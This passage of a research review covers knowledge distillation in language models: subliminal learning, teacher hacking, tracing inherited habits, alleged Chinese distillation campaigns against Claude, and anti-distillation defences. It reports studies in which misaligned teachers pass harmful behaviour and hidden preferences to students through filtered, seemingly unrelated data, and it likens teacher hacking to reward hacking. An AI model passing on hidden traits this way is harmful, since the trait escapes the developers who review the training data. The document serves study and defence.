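$$g^{\top}\Delta\theta_S = -\alpha\varepsilon\,\lVert Jg\rVert^2 \le 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step can't move it away from the trait. The step moves the student towards the trait unless the teacher's change had no effect on the unrelated outputs. As *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out, this guarantee covers only the first step from a shared start, not the many steps of real training.

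Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether subliminal learning persists over multiple training steps. They used a small network with ten outputs for recognising digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student, which had the same starting parameters, saw only random noise and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs. The student then classified 55.3 percent of real digits correctly, compared with about 10 percent for guessing.

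The student's updates pointed very slightly towards better digit recognition on 78 percent of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each update, accuracy fell to 10.1 percent, although the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. The component therefore caused the transfer. Removing it requires a way to measure the trait, so developers can't use this method against a trait nobody has thought of.

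In language models, the change passed from teacher to student may be simple. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that telling a teacher to love cats has much the same effect as adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. A student trained on numbers the teacher wrote acquires a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student.

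This also helps explain why some traits don't transfer. For four of the 16 animals, the vector didn't change the model's stated preference, and students didn't learn to prefer those animals. Different models represent the same concept with different vectors, so a vector that helps explain Qwen's numbers may be useless in another model.

### How fragile the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA, a training method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the parameters. It was also sensitive to the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one case, a student named the wolf in 50.4 percent of answers under the system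 prompt used in training, but in 12.9 percent with no system prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9 percent.

Feng and colleagues, by contrast, tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found that the smallest add-on gave the strongest transfer. With 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that favored cats, the student named the cat 87 percent of the time at rank 1 and 3 percent of the time when all its parameters were trainable. Penalties that kept the student near its starting point also strengthened the effect.

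One proposed explanation is that constraints push a student towards simple solutions, and a liking for cats may be a simpler way to account for the numbers than many small adjustments. Training on more unique examples also helped pass on the preference, and with enough of them even full fine-tuning did so. LoRA is therefore not essential for passing on a hidden trait, and a larger dataset doesn't necessarily dilute it.

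The requirement for a shared start has also turned out to be less strict. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what small base models had in common. They counted a training run as a success if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did:

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median increase in successful runs, in points |
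|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

Hidden traits transfer much more strongly when the teacher and student share starting weights, but some transfer occurs without them. Part of the signal may be that a biased teacher writes some numbers more often. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40 to 92 percent of the transfer remained in one family of models, but only 5 to 36 percent remained in another.

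### Hidden traits in realistic data

Traits also pass through ordinary answers, which are more typical training data than number sequences. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment called phantom transfer, in which a teacher that favors a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, answers everyday instructions. A filter then removes any answer that mentions the subject or hints at the preference. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquire the preference, sometimes even when they come from a different model family than the teacher.

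Of these experiments, this one is probably the closest to the case of a teacher with a political slant. Later work found that people and language models could often identify the preference by reading the filtered answers. The transfer between model families may therefore depend on faint clues in the text, which a better filter might catch.

Smaller habits can also pass from teacher to student. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* tests whether students pick up a teacher's preference for a particular letter in multiple-choice questions. They did in seven of eight models, with shifts of under 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. Useful abilities can transfer too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters answered unrelated instructions, and a student trained on those answers got better at counting letters.

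On-policy distillation doesn't prevent any of this, even though the student never trains on text the teacher wrote. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained teachers to give harmful advice, then used them to score students' answers to harmless prompts. The students became misaligned, more so than students trained with SFT on the teachers' answers. The prompts affected how much misalignment the students picked up, and the teacher determined which kinds of task showed it most.

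Hidden traits transfer most easily when teacher and student share a starting point, as they do in the many 2026 pipelines that distil several specialists into one student. Developers who want to avoid these traits have to test the specialists as well as the training text. Good behaviour can also transfer this way. Askin and colleagues found that distillation from an aligned teacher made misaligned students safe again.

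### Teacher hacking

A student can also get better at imitating its teacher while getting worse at the task. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) calls this teacher hacking, by analogy with reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in the measure used to train it.

Suppose an ideal model would give some answer a probability of 70 percent, the teacher gives it 80 percent and the untrained student gives it 50 percent. As the student moves towards 80, it gets closer to the ideal until it reaches 70, then moves away from it. Its distance from the teacher shrinks the whole time, so a developer who tracks only that distance sees steady progress.

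Nobody can normally measure the distance to the ideal, so Tiapkin and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model, which they called the oracle, in place of the ideal. They briefly trained an 800-million-parameter teacher and a 250-million-parameter student on the oracle's answers. They then trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities on summaries of 200,000 news articles.

When the student trained for 50 passes on a fixed set of summaries, it kept getting closer to the teacher, but its distance from the oracle fell and then rose. The student also matched the teacher better on articles it hadn't trained on, so this isn't ordinary overfitting. The distance from the oracle didn't rise when either the teacher or the student wrote new summaries for every pass.

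Fresh data probably helps because a student trained on a fixed dataset sees the same sampled answer for each article repeatedly, including that answer's peculiarities. Fresh samples show the student more of what the teacher might write, so no single peculiarity has much influence. The toy example can't explain the benefit, because students trained on fresh data ended up closer to both the teacher and the oracle.

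Two further experiments by Tiapkin and colleagues support this. In the first, they kept the number of summaries constant but used fewer articles, with two or five summaries of each. The student's progress towards the teacher hardly changed, but teacher hacking got worse. In the second, they kept all the articles and added more summaries of each, and the student ended up closer to both models.

Hacking may be uncommon in practice, because one to three passes through a fixed dataset caused no harm. The models tested were also small and of an older design. Developers can watch for a warning sign without an oracle. When hacking began, the student's distance from the teacher stopped following its usual straight line on a logarithmic plot.

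However, fresh data doesn't correct the teacher's mistakes. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that if a teacher has missed part of a task's structure, a student can keep matching the teacher more closely while its error on the task itself stops falling.

### Tracing a behaviour to the teacher

Some inherited habits are distinctive enough to identify the teacher from a list of candidates. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) found that shared word sequences were unreliable evidence of the teacher's identity. Part-of-speech patterns, such as an adjective followed by two nouns, worked better because students tend to reuse the ones their teachers prefer.

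A developer who has the teacher, the original student and the distilled student can trace individual sentences. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, had distilled models answer new questions and then calculated the probability that each of the three models gave to every sentence. To compare sentences of different lengths, they used the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

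$$p(\text{sentence}) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p(t_k)\right)$$

If the teacher assigns a sentence a probability of 0.6 and the original student assigns it 0.1, the sentence probably came from the teacher. If both assign it 0.3 and the distilled student assigns it 0.7, distillation has boosted something that the teacher and the original student could already do. Each remaining sentence either mainly reflects the original student or has about the same probability under all three models.

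On difficult mathematics and science questions, more than 70 percent of sentences came from the teacher or were boosted. Teacher sentences were most common near the start, where the model analyses the question and plans its answer. In smaller models, boosted sentences appeared more often in wrong answers than in right ones. A distilled model's bad habit may therefore be one that it already had and that training strengthened.

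This method needs every model's token probabilities, which rules out most closed teachers. It also can't trace a trait that shows up only in decisions, such as an agent's willingness to accept harm. To trace such a trait, a developer can train copies of one student on different teachers' answers to the same questions, as Tang and Yen did. Any consistent difference between the copies must come from the teachers, but the developer has to train an extra student for every suspected teacher.

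## How far developers depend on frontier models for training data

Tracing a model's habit to a particular teacher usually requires access to the student's training, which rival companies don't have. But a company that sells access to a teacher has records of who requested output and how much. In 2026, Anthropic used such records to accuse several Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models, and the US government made similar accusations. There is fairly good evidence that these companies collected a lot of output, but it is much harder to tell how much worse their models would be without it.

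### The accusations and China's response

According to Just Security, in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, aimed at coding and tool use. Moonshot accounted for 3.4 million, on a wider range of tasks, and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic attributed the accounts using network addresses and other technical data, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

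Anthropic made a larger accusation in June. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges with Claude over about six weeks to operators affiliated with Alibaba.

The strongest claim came in September from three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they accused those four companies, along with StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI), of extracting billions of tokens from American models. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

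The published advisory gives little evidence for that judgement, and some of its details are confusing. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and neither GPT-5 nor Claude Sonnet 4.5 was available until after the middle of the year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the advisory doesn't say so.

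China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (July 2026), arguing that they lacked evidence and ignored how soon Chinese models appear after American ones. A short interval makes it less likely that a Chinese model learned much from the newest American one, but doesn't rule out learning from the previous one. The ministry also said that many American companies distil from Chinese models.

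Chinese officials took a softer line in private. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that US officials raised distillation at talks in Chengdu in July. The Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

For the same article, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model. In another project, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate material in languages other than Chinese. Government documents encouraged distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers but did not tell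 companies to use American models.

The Reuters review shows that distillation is widespread and often quite open. But most of the projects it describes are modest, and they don't show how much distillation contributed to China's best models. Reuters' sources disagreed about that. A US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

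### The case that distillation explains the catching up

The fullest public argument comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). It has roughly five premises:

1. Chinese developers collect output from American models on a very large scale.
2. The amount is large compared with what a developer needs for post-training, and it covers skills such as software engineering that are hard to learn from public data.
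3. Training on this output is a cheaper way to gain those skills than developing them independently. It also gives a model a better start in RLVR, because the model can then solve harder problems and learn from them.
4. Chinese developers have few good substitutes, because China's industry for expert-written data and training environments is underdeveloped.
5. One company's gains spread to others, which can distil from its models in turn.

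If all five are true, distillation could explain much of how Chinese developers stay close to the frontier with far fewer chips. CNAS adds that these companies are capable and face fierce competition, so their effort to distill would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it weren't worthwhile.

Most of the evidence for large-scale collection comes from the companies that sell the models, including Anthropic, which has a commercial interest. Still, Anthropic's account is specific, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, considers the evidence of Chinese distillation strong (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

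The claim about volume rests on an estimate by Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026), a reply to Anthropic's post from February, he assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. That gave 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. The same assumption gives these figures for each company:

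| Company | Reported exchanges | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288–720 billion |

CNAS compares the total of 150 to 400 billion tokens with the 6.4 billion that DeepSeek reportedly used for R1's supervised fine-tuning, and concludes that even a third of the total would be larger "by orders of magnitude". A third would be about 8 to 21 times larger, or roughly one order of magnitude. Dividing the total equally is also misleading, because DeepSeek's actual share would be smaller than R1's dataset.

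The comparison holds for MiniMax if the exchanges were as long as Lambert assumed. If they averaged 1,000 tokens, MiniMax and Moonshot together would have collected about 16 billion tokens, less than the 20 billion in the SFT dataset for Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on. Some of the output would also have been unsuitable for training.

Competitive companies' purchases of frontier model output are weaker evidence of dependence than they seem. Output is cheap compared with a data centre, so a company might buy it for a fairly small benefit. Lambert describes distillation as a way to get more computing power without buying chips, which is especially attractive to companies that can't easily buy them.

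The timing of China's progress is also inconclusive evidence of how far its developers depend on American models. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) tracks the gap between the best American and Chinese models on an index of more than 50 benchmarks. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. Most of the catching up therefore happened before the campaigns that Anthropic described, although earlier ones may have gone undetected. SCSP, a think tank that favours stronger protection for American models, acknowledges that benchmark scores can't show how much of the progress came from Chinese engineering and how much from distillation.

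CNAS also acknowledges that nobody has directly measured the effect of distillation. A direct test would be to train a Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. But outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and a full-scale training run could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### The reply that reinforcement learning does most of the work

Lambert accepts that distillation helps but doubts that it is crucial. In February, he judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. He thought MiniMax's and Moonshot's data could meaningfully improve post-training, but only if the companies worked out how to use it, since adding a strong model's answers to the training data can make a student model worse.

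In *How distillation is used today*, from August, he argues that teacher data enters mainly during SFT and mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and post-training. A developer might use about a million prompts with good answers to introduce a kind of reasoning, but it still has to generate and filter more data and run extensive reinforcement learning. As reinforcement learning has grown, the teacher has contributed a smaller share of a model's final performance.

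Lambert expects a teacher to help most when a model enters a new field. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American companies were far ahead. A Chinese developer could collect some prompts, buy answers from a frontier model and use them for a first round of SFT.

Beren Millidge (2026), who works at the AI company Zyphra, argues that teacher data is mostly a "cold start" for RLVR, which produces the major gains in ability. RLVR relies on the model's own attempts, so another model's answers are of little use at that stage. A developer without teacher data could start by training the model on its own correct answers, as in STaR, which takes more compute but can get reinforcement learning started. DeepSeek showed in 2025 that a base model could learn to reason through RLVR alone, though less efficiently and with some odd behaviour.

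According to Millidge, the harder problems in RLVR are building varied environments that a model can't cheat and getting reliable verdicts from verifiers. Developers have to solve these themselves.

This is a good argument against treating Chinese models as copies, but it probably understates what a teacher model can do. Even a small amount of training on teacher data can matter a lot if later stages depend on it, so the share of compute spent on that data doesn't measure its importance. In the OpenThoughts-Agent experiments, reinforcement learning alone barely improved an 8-billion-parameter model, while SFT on a teacher's trajectories followed by reinforcement learning worked well. A larger model might need less help.

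Developers can also use frontier models in reinforcement learning, where the student writes its own answers. Anthropic reported that distillers use Claude to generate reinforcement learning tasks, and that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers. Lambert doubts that the grading helped DeepSeek much, because the numbers were small, model graders are unreliable and the strongest models cost too much to use this way at scale. Cost is less of an obstacle to generating tasks, since the developer's model can attempt each task many times.

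Lambert and the US agencies also disagree about a specific model. The advisory says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which came out in July. Lambert had written a month earlier that the timing made any effect on K3 unlikely. The agencies may have had information he didn't, but they haven't published evidence that would settle the question.

Toner told senators in April that distillation clearly helps Chinese developers but is unlikely to be the only factor, or even the main one. Distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training, but it can't reproduce a whole model.

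### Putting a number on the gain

The most useful estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a company with a tenth of its rivals' compute can make up the difference. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that training on a rival's output shrinks the gap several-fold but doesn't close it. For example, if distillation made a company's compute four times as effective, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to 2.5-fold.

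The estimate draws on three kinds of evidence, the first being the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. Without distillation, matching their scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, would have taken several times more pretraining compute, and matching their scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, would have taken at least a hundred times more. Because the gain varies so much between tests, it is a poor guide to overall ability.

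Epoch therefore also looked at Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so Epoch treats sixfold as an upper limit on the gain from distillation in that case. The third comparison is between OpenAI's full-size and "mini" models. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time, though the smaller model plausibly had several times fewer parameters. GPT-5 mini does worse on some other tests, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

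These comparisons measure savings in pretraining compute, training tokens and parameters respectively, which can't be converted exactly into one another. The OpenAI models also show what a company can do with full access to its own teacher model, while an outsider usually gets only text. "Several-fold" is a reasonable guess at what Chinese developers gain, but not a precise estimate.

The estimate also assumes that the student model is already capable before distillation. On the 2024 AIME, R1's student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 percent, and the one with 32 billion scored 72.6 percent. A company still has to build a strong base model to use a frontier model's output well.

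### Contracts and government action

The main legal restriction on distillation is contractual. OpenAI's terms prohibit customers from using its models' output to "develop models that compete with OpenAI", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* (2026). Anthropic has a similar rule and doesn't offer Claude commercially in China. Breaking these terms is not in itself a crime, although CNAS argues that using fraudulent accounts may be.

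Companies have enforced the terms unevenly. Lambert recalls that academics and small developers in the US worried about the terms in 2022 and 2023, but that no company took action against these groups. Distillation can therefore be tolerated as research or called an "attack", depending on who does it and how they got access.

The US government has mostly threatened action so far. In an April memorandum, the White House promised to help companies defend themselves, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish foreign distillers. In a November report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairs of two House committees recommended imposing costs on "illicit extraction". But Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that as of October the government had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist,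 the Entity List, for distillation.

Blacklisting a company might not cut off its access to American models. CNAS points out that the Commerce Department doesn't currently count answers from an online model as a controlled export. An American company might therefore be allowed to serve a blacklisted customer. CNAS wants the president to use emergency powers to close this gap.

### Hidden reasoning and altered output

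Companies can also make their output less useful to a student model. The simplest way is to hide the reasoning trace and return only the answer or a summary. OpenAI did this starting with its first reasoning model, and Lambert thinks fear of distillation is probably why Google stopped showing Gemini's full traces. Hiding the trace withholds the part of the output that students often learn most from, but it also prevents ordinary users from checking how the model reached its answer.

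Hiding the trace is only a partial defence, because people have found ways to get models to reveal or reconstruct their reasoning. In October, Anthropic responded by restricting changes to earlier parts of a conversation, as Zhou describes. Such restrictions can inconvenience other customers, because some legitimate software also edits conversation histories.

A more elaborate defence leaves the trace visible but changes it so that students learn less from it. The best-known method, antidistillation sampling, adjusts the teacher's raw score for each possible next token:

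$$z'_k = z_k + \lambda d_k$$

Here $z_k$ is the original score for token $k$, and $d_k$ estimates how much training on that token would harm a student. The defender calculates $d_k$ with a small stand-in model. The setting $\lambda$ controls the strength of the defence.

Suppose the teacher gives a sensible word a probability of 99 percent and a nonsensical one 1 percent, and only the nonsensical word would harm a student. Adding 1 to the nonsensical word's score raises its probability to about 3 percent, and adding 4 raises it to about 36 percent. A stronger defence therefore protects the teacher better but makes its text worse for everyone.

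Real traces show the same problem. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that this method could produce meaningless fragments and reasoning in a mixture of languages even when the final answer was correct, so measuring accuracy alone understates the harm to users. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) reports that stronger protection often makes the text noticeably less natural. Hartman (2026) points out in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that strange text is also easy to spot, so a distiller can throw it away.

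Newer methods try to avoid this by letting the teacher reason normally and editing the trace afterwards. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), students trained on rewritten traces performed worse than students trained on the originals. Telling the teacher to write unhelpful traces left students within 3 percent of their usual accuracy. The students were small, with up to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to a large company's model.

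The US agencies recommend a version of this idea, which is to subtly alter responses to suspected distillers. How much this harms ordinary users depends on how often a company suspects the wrong person. Toner warns that many measures against distillation are likely to flag legitimate activity. Customers who are wrongly flagged may never find out that they are getting subtly worse answers, whereas they would notice a blocked account and could complain.

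### Open-weight models as teachers

A developer can avoid most of these restrictions by using a teacher with open weights. Nobody can withdraw a model the developer has already downloaded, and its full reasoning is available. Some licences restrict distillation, but many don't. Lambert notes that builders of open reasoning datasets have struggled to get good results from the strongest teachers, so an open model may be the better choice even for a developer with access to both.

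American companies train on synthetic data from Chinese models. In July 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, pretrained from scratch. Thinking Machines states that it began post-training with SFT on synthetic data from open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. SFT used a small fraction of the post-training compute, and most of the rest went to reinforcement learning. Inkling made more than 30 million attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning, and its reasoning scores rose throughout.

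Inkling performed at about the level of its teacher, Kimi K2.5. It scored higher on the 2026 AIME (97.1 percent to 95.8) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (63.8 percent to 51.3), but lower on Humanity's Last Exam with tools (46.0 percent to 50.2). The case fits Lambert's and Millidge's account well, since initial training on a teacher's outputs and a lot of reinforcement learning produced a competitive model. It doesn't show how Inkling would have done without the teacher's outputs.

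It also supports the Chinese ministry's claim that American developers distil from Chinese models, at least in this instance. But Moonshot published its model for others to download, while Anthropic had barred the Chinese companies from using Claude.

Open teacher models can make it hard to tell where training data came from. If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 partly on Claude's output, Inkling may have learned something from Claude through it, even if Thinking Machines never used Claude. Critics call this "distillation washing". Outsiders would struggle to trace this because companies publish little about their training data. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found "almost nothing of interest" in the documentation of Inkling's training data.

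### What would happen if access ended

Developers are unlikely to lose all access to frontier models while companies sell their best models to the public. Lambert expects companies to keep selling them and thinks blocking every indirect route would be almost impossible. But companies could release their strongest models late or only to selected customers, which Epoch expects would make it harder for followers to keep up through distillation.

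Millidge doesn't think losing access to frontier models would slow Chinese developers much. They could hire experts in China to write solutions, as American companies already do through firms such as Scale and Mercor. He suspects they distil mainly because it is cheaper and easier than managing people.

Interconnected, a newsletter whose author visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026, gives a less optimistic account of the current supply of data. One team had tried Chinese data vendors and found the quality poor. But the newsletter predicts that the market will grow if demand increases and that the setback will only be temporary. Independent companies such as Moonshot and MiniMax would suffer most, while developers inside large technology companies could draw on data from their other businesses.

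The accusation against Alibaba complicates that distinction. If Anthropic is right, the largest known campaign came from one of the technology giants. Alibaba may still need output from American models less than smaller companies do, but Claude's output evidently had some value to it even though it has its own data.

US officials expect a larger effect. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, arguing that distilled abilities may not hold up as detection improves. A student model keeps its abilities after its developer loses access to the teacher model, so this can only be true of future models. The Shanghai researchers who used o1 similarly warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

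Nobody has published a good estimate of the delay. For computing power, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. That forecast does not measure the value of American teacher models, but the two restrictions would probably make each other worse, because a company without a teacher model needs more compute to find good solutions itself.

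The effect would also vary by subject. In mathematics, strong open teachers are available, answers are easy to check, and models can already solve many problems. In a field where only closed frontier models perform well and answers are hard to check, a developer would have to pay experts or wait for an open model to catch up. The wait could be longer if the makers of open models had also relied on closed ones.

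### Developers with no stronger teacher

The company with the best model has no better outside model to distill from, but it still uses plenty of synthetic data. Lambert says that frontier companies keep some models for internal use, to generate training data. He also believes that Claude Sonnet at one point overtook the larger Claude Opus partly because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet from versions of Opus. The small models that these companies sell are often distilled from larger models in the same family, as Google's Gemini Flash is.

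A developer can use its previous generation of models to write or clean pretraining data for its largest model. Millidge suspects that most Western companies do this, and notes that OpenAI emphasised synthetic pretraining data when it released GPT-5.

New abilities have to come from sources other than frontier models. Millidge points to the experts whom American companies pay billions of dollars to solve problems and write down their reasoning, which he calls distilling from humans. Reinforcement learning is the other main source, because a verifier can confirm that a solution is correct even if no earlier model could have written it. The developer can then train specialist models in different subjects and combine them, or use the model as its own teacher by giving the teacher extra information in the prompt.

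CNAS describes how these gains build on one another. A model that improves through reinforcement learning can write better data for pretraining the next model, which then starts reinforcement learning from a higher level. A follower with access to the leader's output can skip some of these rounds, while the leader pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones.
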